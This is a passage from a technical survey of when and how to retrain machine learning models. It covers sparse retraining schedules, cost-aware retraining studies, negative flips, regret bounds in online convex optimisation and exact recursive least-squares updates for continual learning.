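Sima and colleagues extend the theory to data whose distribution changes abruptly, when the number of changes is known but their dates are not. Their learner adds up its losses since the last retraining. If the total is higher than the learning curve allows, the learner flags a change, discards the earlier data and restarts the retraining schedule. Its guarantee matches that of a learner given the dates, up to logarithmic factors.

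Under steady drift, the saving is much smaller. If the distribution moves by at most γ per round, the guarantee allows for about *T*γ^(1/3) retrainings, again up to logarithmic factors. When γ is one in a million, that is one retraining every hundred rounds, or 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 20 for doubling on stable data.

Discarding old data after a change also removes the protection against forgetting. If the kiosk owner discards the beach records when the ski season starts, the model will have to learn the beach task again in June. This version of the schedule keeps the model accurate on current data, but not necessarily on all past tasks.

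Sima and colleagues construct two classes of models for which no rule limited to two retrainings can do well on both without information about which class is being trained. For at least one of the classes, any such rule has a total loss that exceeds the best possible by a factor growing as a power of *T*. Doubling requires no knowledge of the curve, which is consistent with this result because it uses about log₂ *T* retrainings.

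*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes a database system that uses doubling in practice. A small model helps decide which items to pass to an expensive language model, and the system retrains the small model whenever its labelled sample has doubled. Retraining costs very little compared with running the language model.

### Studies of when to retrain

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on the harm errors cause as well as the cost of training. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) weighs the cost of retraining against a staleness cost, the performance lost by keeping a model trained on old data. The staleness cost depends on how people use the model. If only the prices of studio apartments have changed, a model used mostly to price mansions gains little from retraining. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calls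 the gap between the deployed model and a continuously updated one "learning debt", and recommends retraining when the expected cost of staleness exceeds the cost of intervening.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put both costs into one formula:

total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in each period

In this formula, α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. (It is unrelated to the exponent of the learning curve.) Regol and colleagues prove that if training on one more period's data changes the error rate by at most *L* in any period, the best schedule over *T* periods has at most *T* − √(α/*L*) retrainings. Over ten periods with *L* at one percentage point, the best schedule therefore has no retrainings once α exceeds 0.81.

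Their method, UPF, uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast the accuracy of current and future ones. It retrains when a cautious estimate of the total cost is lower with a new model than without one. They compared it with CARA, the cost-aware method from the 2023 paper, and with methods that retrain when they detect a change in the data, using five real and two synthetic data sets. Averaged over a range of α values, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven data sets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays.

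The following results cover eight periods of predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. The best possible schedule requires knowing every model's future accuracy. ADWIN is one of the change detectors.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible schedule | 0 | 66% | 2.68 | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 |
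| UPF | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 65% | 2.78 | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 |
| ADWIN (5% level) | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 |

On this changing data set, when retraining takes few resources, the best schedule retrains in most periods. It is 17 percentage points more accurate than the best schedule for when retraining takes many resources, which never retrains. The gain in accuracy may or may not justify the resources that frequent retraining takes.

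Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, got a different result for retail sales. The study tested ten forecasting methods, five of them neural networks, on 28,298 daily series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each method trained one model on all the series in a data set. Zanotti varied the retraining interval from one week to a year, which was the length of the test period.

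For most methods, retraining less often hardly changed the accuracy of single-number forecasts. Even without any retraining during the year, accuracy fell by less than 5%, and on the weekly data it often improved. Forecasts of the range of likely sales lost more accuracy, up to 5 or 6% on the daily data. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%, though neural networks on the daily data saved less. Zanotti estimates that daily forecasts for a retailer about the size of Walmart would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and about $250,000 with none, if computing costs $3.50 an hour.

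Zanotti attributes the steady accuracy to stable demand in both data sets. Training on many series together also seems to help. Zanotti's follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), includes two standard methods that fit each series separately, and both became steadily less accurate as they were retrained less often. The kiosk's model learns from a single series, so it resembles these methods more than it does the pooled models.

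### Correct predictions that become wrong

Retraining controls the average loss on old data, but it does not protect each old prediction. A "negative flip" is an example that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data with different random starting weights. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the test images went from right to wrong. When the new model had twice as much training data as the old one, the error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the images still flipped to wrong.

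Language models show the same problem. In experiments on text classification, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips even after slight changes to training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates within families of openly available language models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old model had solved. These updates changed more than the amount of training data, so Yan and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about retraining itself.

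Flips can cause problems even when accuracy rises. *(Don’t) Forget About It* (Sood, 2025) gives the example of a financial firm whose staff handle the cases a model gets wrong. If a new version is better on loans but worse on fraud, the firm has to retrain or reassign staff. In a small experiment on income data, continued training produced 566 negative flips. A penalty on any increase in an example's loss reduced this to 29 and lowered validation accuracy by half a percentage point. Yan and colleagues reduced flips from 6.44% to 2.35% by penalising differences from the old model's outputs, most heavily where the old model was right.

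Retraining less often leaves fewer opportunities for such flips. In Zanotti's follow-up, most pooled models gave steadier single-number forecasts when they were retrained less often. A single retraining can still change many predictions at once, so each new version still needs testing.

### What a sparse schedule does not solve

Doubling removes nearly all the repeated computation, but the program must still store every record for the next retraining. A rule that requires deleting records after a year gets in the way of 20 retrainings as much as a million. The last of the 20 retrainings also has to process 524,288 examples before the new model is ready.

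The model also becomes stale between retrainings, and with doubling the gaps keep growing. If the kiosk's model retrains after 512 days of sales, the next retraining comes 512 days later. A competitor who opens the day after a retraining could distort the forecasts for almost 17 months. *The Challenger* (2025) finds a similar problem in deciding when to switch to a model that uses a new data source. Evenly spaced retraining dates always include one within a fixed interval of the best time to switch, but when the intervals grow geometrically, as in doubling, the possible gap grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A rule that also retrains when losses rise can shorten the delay, but it cannot replace records the learner no longer has.

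## Regret: comparing an online learner with the best model in hindsight

The guarantees for sparse retraining depend on assumptions about the data, such as independent examples or a limited rate of drift. Regret makes it possible to give guarantees that hold for every stream, whatever produced it. It is the learner's total loss over the stream minus the total loss of a comparator. In the standard version, static regret, the comparator is the hindsight-optimal offline learner, the fixed model with the lowest total loss:

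Regret = Σ ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) − min Σ ℓₜ(*w*)

Here ℓₜ is the loss in round *t*, *w*ₜ is the learner's model in that round, both sums run over all *T* rounds, and the minimum is over all fixed models *w*. In the four-day kiosk example, the incremental learner's regret was 1.15 − 0.93 = 0.22, and the regret of retraining every evening was 2.63 − 0.93 = 1.70.

The idea of regret is older than machine learning. According to Orabona, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 judging a decision by how far it falls short of the best one for the circumstances. The name seems to come from John Milnor, and Savage disliked it because he found it "charged with emotion". Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

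### Why total loss, and why a fixed comparator

An incremental learner's model changes every round, so there is no finished model to test. Because people rely on each prediction when it is made, the natural score is the sum of the losses over all rounds.

That sum alone is not a good measure of the learner, because some streams are harder than others. If the labels are coin flips, every learner does badly. Subtracting the comparator's loss removes the part that no fixed model could have avoided. A comparator that could change freely every round would be useless, because it would predict every coin flip correctly and no learner could come close.

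When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the best strategy is a single fixed model, so it is a natural comparator. If the stream changes, even the best fixed model may be poor, and a comparator that changes over time can be more informative.

Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, defines an algorithm's regret as the worst case over all allowed sequences of losses. The losses must be bounded, because otherwise an adversary could make the first one so large that nothing later would make up for it. The set of models also needs some limit or structure, or an adversary could penalise whatever model the learner picks and always leave some other model with no loss.

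### Sublinear regret and negative regret

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose a learner's regret after *T* rounds is at most 2√*T*. Its average excess loss per round over the best fixed model is then at most 0.2 after 100 rounds, 0.02 after 10,000, and 0.002 after a million. If the bound is instead *T*/10, the average excess can stay at 0.1 forever.

Researchers often call a learner with sublinear regret a "no-regret" learner. The name is a little misleading, because the learner's total regret may still grow without limit, and its predictions may be bad if every fixed model it is compared with predicts badly.

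Regret can also be negative, because the learner can change its model while the comparator stays fixed. In Orabona's guessing game, where the loss is the squared error, suppose the numbers are 0 for 100 rounds and 1 for the next 100. A player who starts at 0 and then always repeats the previous number loses 1 in total. The best fixed guess, 0.5, loses 0.25 every round, or 50 in total, so the regret is −49. A regret guarantee must also cover a sequence that alternates between 1 and 0, on which the same player loses 1 every round and has a regret of 150 after 200 rounds.

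### Retraining every round can fail

Retraining on all past data before each prediction is an online algorithm called follow the leader, because the learner always uses the model that would have done best so far. In the guessing game, that model is the average of the past numbers, and Orabona proves that the algorithm's regret is at most 4 + 4 ln *T*.

The proof uses an imaginary learner that gets each number before choosing its model, and so uses the leader one round early. This learner's total loss is never more than that of the best fixed model. In the last round it uses the best fixed model. Over the earlier rounds, the leader at that point has done at least as well as any other fixed model, and the same argument applies one round further back. The real learner's regret is therefore at most the total gap between its losses and the imaginary learner's. In round *t* the new number moves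 the average by at most 1/*t*, so the gap in that round is at most a small multiple of 1/*t*, and these gaps add up to at most a multiple of ln *T*.

The argument fails if the leader can change a lot between rounds. Orabona's example has one weight between −1 and 1 and losses of the form *zw*, where *z* is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. After the first round the total past loss is −0.5*w*, which is lowest at *w* = 1, so the learner uses that weight and loses 1. The total is now 0.5*w*, which is lowest at *w* = −1, so the learner switches to −1 and loses 1 again. This repeats in every later round. A fixed weight of 0 would lose nothing, so the regret after *T* rounds is about *T*.

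Linear losses like these can arise in ordinary prediction. If every label *y* is 1 or −1 and the loss is the absolute error, then the loss for a prediction *w* between −1 and 1 is 1 − *yw*, which is linear in *w*. The constant 1 cancels in the regret. Apart from the half-weight first round, the example is therefore a stream of alternating labels, and follow the leader predicts the wrong extreme each time even though it retrains perfectly on all the past data.

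### Curvature or a penalty steadies the leader

A curved loss removes the problem. With the squared error ½(*w* − *y*)² on labels that alternate between 1 and −1, the leader is again the average of the past labels, which soon settles near 0. A learner that starts at 0 and then plays the leader has a regret of about 6 over 10,000 rounds.

A penalty can supply curvature when the loss has none. Follow the regularised leader minimises the sum of the past losses plus a penalty such as ½λ*w*². With the losses *zw*, its weight is −1/λ times the sum of the past *z* values, cut off at −1 and 1. In the alternating example that sum is always 0.5 or −0.5, so the weight is only ±0.5/λ.

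A heavier penalty is not always better. On a stream where *z* is −1 every round, the best weight is 1, and a heavy penalty makes the learner take longer to reach it. The table gives the regret on both streams over 10,000 rounds, starting from *w* = 0.

| Penalty λ | Regret, alternating stream | Regret, constant stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (follow the leader) | 9,999.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
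| 10,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |

With λ = √*T* = 100, the regret is about ½√*T* on both. Orabona proves that a penalty growing in proportion to √*t* keeps regret to order √*T* for all convex losses with bounded slopes. The learner does not need to know *T* in advance or restrict its weights to a bounded set. *Regret Bound by Variation for Online Convex Optimization* (2011) mentions another repair, which follows a randomly perturbed leader.

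Minimising all the past losses every round is still retrospective retraining and has the same drawbacks. But the same worst-case bound holds if the learner replaces each past loss with its tangent line at the weights it used in that round. It then needs only the sum of the past gradients. With a fixed penalty and no limits on the weights, the update is exactly one gradient step per round, with a learning rate of 1/λ.

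### Zinkevich's bound for gradient descent

*Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced online gradient descent for arbitrary sequences of convex losses and showed that its regret is of order √*T*. The learner takes a gradient step on the newest loss. If the step takes the weights outside the allowed set, the learner moves them to the nearest allowed point.

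Suppose the allowed set is convex, no two points in it are more than *D* apart, and no gradient is longer than *G*. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient in round *t*, η a constant learning rate, and *u* any fixed comparator in the set. Orabona's version of the proof has five steps.

1. A convex loss never dips below its tangent, so the learner's excess loss in round *t* satisfies

   ℓₜ(*w*ₜ) − ℓₜ(*u*) ≤ *g*ₜ·(*w*ₜ − *u*)

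2. Expanding the square gives the distance to *u* after the gradient step:

   ‖*w*ₜ − η*g*ₜ − *u*‖² = ‖*w*ₜ − *u*‖² − 2η *g*ₜ·(*w*ₜ − *u*) + η²‖*g*ₜ‖²

Projecting onto a convex set never moves a point further from any member of the set, so ‖*w*ₜ₊₁ − *u*‖² is at most the right-hand side.

3. Rearranging gives a bound on the quantity from step 1:

   *g*ₜ·(*w*ₜ − *u*) ≤ (‖*w*ₜ − *u*‖² − ‖*w*ₜ₊₁ − *u*‖²)/(2η) + η‖*g*ₜ‖²/2

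4. Summing over all rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last. The last has a minus sign, so dropping it leaves a valid bound:

   Regret ≤ *D*²/(2η) + η*G*²*T*/2

5. The learning rate η = *D*/(*G*√*T*) makes the two terms equal and gives

   Regret ≤ *DG*√*T*

The first term in step 4 comes from starting far from the comparator, and smaller steps increase it. The second arises because the learner predicts before receiving the loss, and larger steps increase it. On the alternating stream, *D* is 2 and *G* is 1, so for 10,000 rounds the learning rate is 0.02 and the regret bound is 200. The weight moves between 0.01 and −0.01, and the actual regret is about 100.

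So a learner that stores only its current weights has a guarantee that follow the leader lacks, even when follow the leader has every record and unlimited computing time. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, although *D* and *G* may grow with it.

The learning rate in step 5 requires knowing *T*. If *T* is unknown, the rate *D*/(*G*√*t*) in round *t* works instead and raises the bound to at most 1.5*DG*√*T*. But this version needs the weights to stay in a bounded set. Orabona gives an example without that restriction, in which the loss is −*w* for the first half of the stream and *w* for the second. The learner's weight climbs during the first half, and the later steps are too small to bring it back in time. With learning rates of 1/√*t* and 10,000 rounds, its regret against the weight 0 is more than 40,000.

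### Logarithmic regret for curved losses

A loss is strongly convex if, for some positive μ, it rises above each of its tangents by at least ½μ times the squared distance from the point of contact. The kiosk's squared loss has curvature *x*², where *x* is the temperature input, so it is strongly convex as long as *x* stays away from zero. On days of 10 degrees or more, the curvature is at least 1.

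Strong convexity improves the first step of the proof by subtracting ½μ‖*w*ₜ − *u*‖² from the right-hand side. With a learning rate of 1/(μ*t*), the multiplier of ‖*w*ₜ − *u*‖² in the sum becomes

½μ*t* − ½μ(*t* − 1) − ½μ = 0

All the distance terms disappear, apart from a final negative one that the proof can drop. What remains is half the sum of *G*²/(μ*t*), so

Regret ≤ (*G*²/2μ)(1 + ln *T*)

Hazan and colleagues first proved this logarithmic bound in 2006. In the guessing game, where *G* and μ are both 2, it gives 1 + ln *T*, or about 10 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 200 from the general bound *DG*√*T*. With this learning rate, each gradient step in the game produces exactly the average of the past numbers, so the incremental update gives the same model as full retraining.

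The logarithmic bound can be larger than the √*T* bound. With *D* and *G* equal to 1 and μ equal to 0.01, it is 50(1 + ln *T*), which stays above √*T* until about half a million rounds. The curvature of the losses may also be unknown in advance. *Gradient-Only Online Convex Optimization with a Single Quadratic Leader* (2026) proves two bounds for the same algorithm, one of order √*T* for general convex losses and another for strongly convex losses.

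Linear regression with several weights needs a different argument because the squared loss on a single example is not strongly convex. That loss depends on only one linear combination of the weights and is flat in the other directions. The ridge and forward updates still achieve regret of order log *T* by keeping a summary of all past inputs.

### What no learner can avoid

A coin-flip example shows that √*T* is the best possible order of regret for general convex losses. Take weights between −1 and 1 and losses *zw*, where *z* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner picks each weight before the flip, so its expected loss is zero. In hindsight, one side of the coin has usually come up more often than the other, and the best fixed weight has a total loss of minus that surplus. The expected surplus is about 0.8√*T*, so every learner's expected regret is about 80 over 10,000 rounds. For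 each learner, at least one sequence of flips must therefore produce at least that much regret. Orabona extends the argument to any bounded convex set of weights and gets a lower bound of about 0.35*DG*√*T*, roughly a third of what gradient descent guarantees.

The regret in this argument comes from chance patterns that are visible only afterwards, so it arises even without an adversary. A learner cannot remove this regret by storing more data or computing for longer.

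For squared error, the best possible order is log *T*. Orabona notes this for the guessing game, and a short calculation confirms it. Suppose a probability *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each number in the stream is then 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. After *n* numbers, of which *k* were 1, the guess with the lowest expected loss is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even this guess has an expected squared distance from *p* of 1/(6(*n* + 2)), which adds to its loss each round. The best fixed guess in hindsight also beats *p* itself, by an expected total of 1/6. Adding these up, every learner's expected regret is at least

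(1/6)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*T* + 1))

which is more than (ln *T*)/6.

The guessing game is linear regression with one weight and an input that is always 1, so the same lower bound applies to online linear regression. For *d* weights, a stream can consist of *d* separate guessing games, each with an input that involves only one of the weights. If each game lasts *T*/*d* rounds, the regret is at least (*d*/6) ln(*T*/*d*). (With the factor of one half in the squared loss, these figures halve.)

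These lower bounds describe the worst streams, and many streams are easier. The proof for gradient descent uses the sum of the squared gradient lengths, which can be far below *G*²*T*. Orabona describes learning rates that adjust to that sum as the stream goes on, without requiring it in advance. They improve the guarantee when the gradients are small.

### From low regret to good predictions on new data

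Regret is measured on a particular stream, but if the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, a low-regret learner can also produce a model that predicts well on new data. Online-to-batch conversion does this by running the learner through the examples once and averaging the *T* models it used.

It works because the learner chooses each model before seeing that round's example. For *w*ₜ, example *t* is therefore a fair test, and its expected loss on the example equals its expected loss on any new one. The average of these expected losses is at most the comparator's expected loss plus the expected regret divided by *T*. If the loss is convex, the averaged model does at least as well as the models do on average. Writing *L* for the expected loss on a new example and *w̄* for the averaged model,

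E[*L*(*w̄*)] ≤ *L*(*u*) + E[Regret]/*T*

Zinkevich's bound makes the last term at most *DG*/√*T*. With *D* = 2, *G* = 1 and 10,000 examples, the averaged model's expected loss is within 0.02 of the best fixed model's.

That is an average over possible samples, and a particular sample may give a worse result. For losses between 0 and 1, Orabona shows that adding 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/*T*) gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and *T* = 10,000 examples, the extra term is about 0.054.

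If the loss is not convex, the average of several good models may be a bad one. The learner can instead pick one of its *T* models at random, or set aside part of the data and pick the model that does best on it. Orabona finds that all these methods match the guarantee for full training on the same sample, up to logarithmic factors. On independent data, a single pass of updates that each take little compute can therefore have nearly as good a worst-case guarantee as full training, but the two models may still differ in accuracy on a given data set.

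The guarantee covers only the first pass, because on later passes the model has already been updated on the same examples, so they are no longer fair tests. The guarantee also requires the examples to be independent. If the summer examples come before the winter ones, a winter example is not a fair test of how well the model would forecast in summer.

### Building an online learner from retrained models

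Online-to-batch conversion turns an online learner into an offline one. In *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, Foster, Han and colleagues (2024) study the reverse, where an online learner must rely on an offline training program's output. They assume one rule in a known class generates the labels, possibly with noise. Before each round, the program trains on all past data and returns an estimate of that rule. Each estimate's total error on the past inputs, measured against the true rule, is at most β. The learner receives the past inputs and the estimates, but not the labels.

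Using the latest estimate can lead to many mistakes, even when every estimate fits the past data perfectly. Suppose a filter gives each message a score from 1 to 1,023 and flags it if the score reaches a threshold *k*, which can be anything from 1 to 1,024. The true threshold is 1,024, so no message should be flagged. The messages arrive with scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 1,023. After *t* messages, a threshold of *t* + 1 fits all the past data. If the offline program returns that threshold each time, the filter wrongly flags every next message and makes 1,023 mistakes.

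A learner that remembers the past inputs can do much better. It keeps every threshold that is consistent with the data so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining thresholds, so it makes at most ten mistakes. This is the classical halving algorithm, and Foster and colleagues extend it to estimates that contain errors. Their learner keeps every rule that is close enough to all the estimates so far, measuring closeness to each estimate only on the inputs that the program used to produce it. It predicts with one of these rules, chosen at random.

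For a finite class *F* of |*F*| rules, the learner's total error is at most of order (β + 1) log |*F*|. Foster and colleagues show that no learner restricted to this information can improve on that order in the worst case. For standard problems, the best offline programs achieve a β of order log |*F*|, and the best online learner with full access to the labels has a total error of the same order. Using offline estimates therefore at most squares the error, up to constant factors.

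Memory of past inputs is essential. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner using only the latest estimate can have an error proportional to the number of rules rather than to its logarithm, however it uses that estimate. Storing all the earlier estimates does not help if the learner has discarded the inputs. This conflicts with incremental learning, which aims to avoid storing the past.

Computation is a further obstacle. Keeping track of every plausible rule is impractical for a large class, and under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm of this kind has a useful guarantee in general. Conditional density estimation, in which the learner predicts a probability for every possible label, is an exception. There, if any efficient online learner exists, so does one that works from offline estimates.

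## Updates that give the same model as full retraining

Some models can learn incrementally without forgetting or retraining on past data. The main example is linear regression with a ridge penalty, where the learner can discard each example after one use and still have, after every round, exactly the weights that retraining on all the data would give. Engineers know this update as recursive least squares, and Peng and Vidal (2025) trace it to Gauss in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*.

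### Deriving the update

With one weight, the retrained model is Σ*xy* / (λ + Σ*x*²), so a program needs to keep only two running sums. With *d* weights, the denominator becomes a matrix *A*, which is a *d* × *d* table of numbers, and the numerator becomes a list *b* of *d* numbers:

*A*ₜ = λ*I* + Σ *x*ₛ*x*ₛᵀ

*b*ₜ = Σ *y*ₛ*x*ₛ

Both sums run over the first *t* examples. *I* is the identity matrix, and *x*ₛ*x*ₛᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of inputs in example *s*. Let *w*ₜ be the model retrained on the first *t* examples. The gradient of the penalised loss is zero at its minimum, so *A*ₜ*w*ₜ = *b*ₜ.

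A new example adds *x*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ to *A* and *y*ₜ*x*ₜ to *b*. Therefore

*A*ₜ*w*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁*w*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ*x*ₜ = *A*ₜ*w*ₜ₋₁ + (*y*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁·*x*ₜ)*x*ₜ

where the second step replaces *A*ₜ₋₁ with *A*ₜ − *x*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of *A*ₜ gives the update:

*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ + *A*ₜ⁻¹*x*ₜ(*y*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁·*x*ₜ)

The correction is the inverse matrix times the input times the prediction error. This derivation also proves, by induction, that the update matches retraining. Before any data arrive, the retrained model and the learner's model are both zero. If the two agree after *t* − 1 examples, they also agree after *t*, by the equations above.

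Inverting a *d* × *d* matrix from scratch takes about *d*³ operations. The Sherman–Morrison formula gets the new inverse from the old one in about *d*²:

*A*ₜ⁻¹ = *A*ₜ₋₁⁻¹ − (*A*ₜ₋₁⁻¹*x*ₜ)(*A*ₜ₋₁⁻¹*x*ₜ)ᵀ / (1 + *x*ₜᵀ*A*ₜ₋₁⁻¹*x*ₜ)

Multiplying the right-hand side by *A*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ*x*ₜᵀ gives *I*, which confirms the formula. With 1,000 weights, each example takes on the order of a million operations instead of a billion, and the number does not grow with the length of the stream.

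Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the penalty is 1, so *A* starts at 1. The first example has input 1 and label 2. *A* rises to 2, the prediction error is 2, and the weight becomes 0 + (1/2) × 2 = 1. The second example has input 2 and label 3. *A* rises to 6, the model predicts 2, and the weight becomes 1 + (2/6)(3 − 2) = 1.33. Retraining on both examples gives the same weight, (1 × 2 + 2 × 3)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 8/6. If the examples arrive in the opposite order, the weight goes from 0 to 1.2 and then to 1.33.

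With several weights, the inverse also determines the direction of the correction. In the earlier two-task example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and labels 1 and 0, fitting task 2 completely lowered the prediction on task 1 from 1 to 0.64. With a penalty of 0.01, the ridge update gives weights of (0.99, 0) after task 1 and an inverse matrix with 0.99 and 100 on the diagonal. The correction for task 2 therefore goes almost entirely into the second weight, which does not affect the prediction on task 1. The new weights, (0.985, −0.727), predict 0.985 on task 1 and 0.009 on task 2.

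### Why nothing is lost

Expanding the squares in the penalised loss shows why the learner can discard the examples:

½ *w*ᵀ*A*ₜ*w* − *b*ₜ·*w* + ½ Σ *y*ₛ²

The last term is the same for every *w*, so it doesn't affect which model is best. Two streams with the same *A* and *b* give the same retrained model, and still do after both receive the same new data. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The current weights can replace *b* because *b*ₜ = *A*ₜ*w*ₜ, so the learner needs to store only the matrix *A*ₜ and the weights *w*ₜ.

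Some other models have small summaries too. *Relative Loss Bounds for On-Line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family* (Azoury and Warmuth, 2001) studies a group of probability distributions that includes the Gaussian and the gamma. For these, a count and a running sum are enough to reproduce the best fit to all past data. Gaussian naive Bayes also matches batch training, because it needs only counts, sums and sums of squares for each class. Most models have no such summary. In logistic regression, a standard linear classification method, for example, the sum of the past losses generally has no exact fixed-size description.

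This kind of summary does not make the data anonymous. After a single example, subtracting the penalty from *A* leaves the products of that example's inputs, which reveal the inputs up to a change of sign. A program can remove a person's record from the summary by subtracting the record's products, but it needs the record again to compute them.

### Staying close to the old weights

Azoury and Warmuth give another description of the same update. Let *U* be the penalised total loss on all the data before the new example, and let *v* be the old weights, which minimise it. The Bregman divergence from *v* to *w* is the gap between *U* and its tangent at *v*:

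Δ(*w*, *v*) = *U*(*w*) − *U*(*v*) − (*w* − *v*)·∇*U*(*v*)

The gradient ∇*U*(*v*) is zero because *v* minimises *U*, so the divergence is *U*(*w*) − *U*(*v*), the extra loss on past data from moving from *v* to *w*. Since *U*(*v*) is constant, minimising the divergence plus the loss on the new example is the same as minimising the total loss on old and new data, which is retraining.

For linear regression, the divergence is ½(*w* − *v*)ᵀ*A*(*w* − *v*), a squared distance that *A* stretches in the directions where past data lie. In the one-weight example, *A* is 2 and the old weight is 1 before the second example arrives. The learner minimises

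½ × 2(*w* − 1)² + ½(2*w* − 3)²

and the answer is again 1.33. In the two-task example, moving the first weight costs 101 times as much as moving the second by the same small distance. The penalty that Levinstein and colleagues place on movement treats all directions alike, so it slows learning in directions where nothing needs protection.

The result holds for any differentiable convex losses, provided that a minimum exists, but it saves memory only when *U* has a short description. For the squared loss, *A* and the old weights determine *U* up to a constant. For logistic regression, the learner would generally have to store all the past examples to compute the divergence.

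### Networks with fixed features

A neural network's last layer usually takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it. If the earlier layers never change, those outputs are fixed features of the input, and training the last layer by ridge regression is a linear problem even though the whole network is nonlinear.

Wang and colleagues use this ridge update in a network whose hidden layers have fixed random weights. Each hidden layer receives the original input and the previous layer's features. Each also has its own output weights, which the ridge update trains, and the network combines the layers' predictions, for example by averaging them. When data arrive in batches, a matrix version of the Sherman–Morrison formula allows the update to process a batch at once. A batch of 50 examples requires inverting a 50 × 50 matrix, however many features there are.

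Wang and colleagues describe this network as free of forgetting. Their theorem shows something more specific, which is that the output weights match those of an offline learner that trains again on all the data so far. That offline learner has the same random hidden layers, so a network that also trains its hidden layers may still do better. (Wang and colleagues derive a forward version of the update too, and bound the regret of both.)

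Pretrained models offer better features than random layers. The usual method freezes a large network already trained on other data and applies the ridge update to a new output layer. For classification, each class has its own column of output weights, with a label of 1 for examples of that class and 0 for the rest. All the columns share one matrix *A*. When a new class appears, its label for every old example is 0, so the learner adds a column of zeros to *b*. A program that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later therefore ends up with the same classifier as ridge regression on all four together, even though cats and cows were never in the same batch.

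*Exemplar-Free Analytic Learning for Multi-Label Audio Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses this method to add new sound classes without keeping old recordings. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) applies it to a large language model, where a ridge classifier on features from the lower layers estimates which task an input belongs to.

Matching joint ridge regression is useful only if joint ridge regression is a good classifier. With 100 equally common classes, each class's label column has 99 zeros for every 1. *One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) therefore weights the classes to balance them. Exact reweighting requires a separate matrix for each class, so the method stores approximations instead.

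### The price of exactness

The matrix *A* has *d*² entries. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (Voss, Hale and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed random layer to expand frozen image features to *d* = 10,000 dimensions. At four bytes per number, *A* then takes 381.5 MiB, while the list of sums for 100 classes takes 3.8 MiB. For a model with a million trained weights, *A* would take four terabytes.

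This takes less space than storing the data only if the stream is long enough. In a network like that of Wang and colleagues, a layer with 1,000 random features and 100 original inputs needs a matrix of 1.21 million numbers. The raw inputs take less space until the stream reaches about 12,000 examples.

Voss and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the diagonal of *A* exactly and compressing the rest. On five image benchmarks, this cut the stored data by 90.7%, and accuracy stayed within 0.09 percentage points of the exact method. An exact match with retraining is not always the best use of limited memory. With memory fixed at 16 to 80 MiB, using many features with a compressed matrix gave higher accuracy than using fewer features with an exact one in 17 of 18 configurations, by up to 2.19 points.

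The other drawback is that the features must stay fixed. In the one-weight example, the learner stores *A* = 6 and *b* = 8 after inputs 1 and 2. If the earlier layers then change so that both examples produce a feature of 1, retraining would need *A* = 3 and *b* = 5, but the learner cannot compute these from 6 and 8 without the original examples. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) calls this a dilemma, since frozen features limit what the model can learn and changing them makes the stored matrix invalid.

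Two methods partly get around the problem. *One Adapter, One Pass* keeps the pretrained network frozen but trains a small added module on each task. It then estimates how the features have moved and corrects the stored sums, so the result is no longer exact. *AnaCP* (2025) adapts the features with an extra layer computed by formula instead of by gradient steps. With a strong pretrained model, its accuracy was comparable to that of joint training on all the tasks.

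Rounding is a more practical worry. Peng and Vidal warn that recursive least squares is prone to numerical errors, and that pretrained features can make them worse because such features often nearly duplicate one another. The updates give the same model as retraining in exact arithmetic, but in a long-running program, rounding errors may build up and make the two models differ.

### The Ideal Continual Learner

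In theory, the same idea extends beyond linear regression. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) defines a learner that keeps a set of models instead of a single one. It starts with every model in the class. After each task, it keeps, from the models that remain, only those with the lowest loss on that task.

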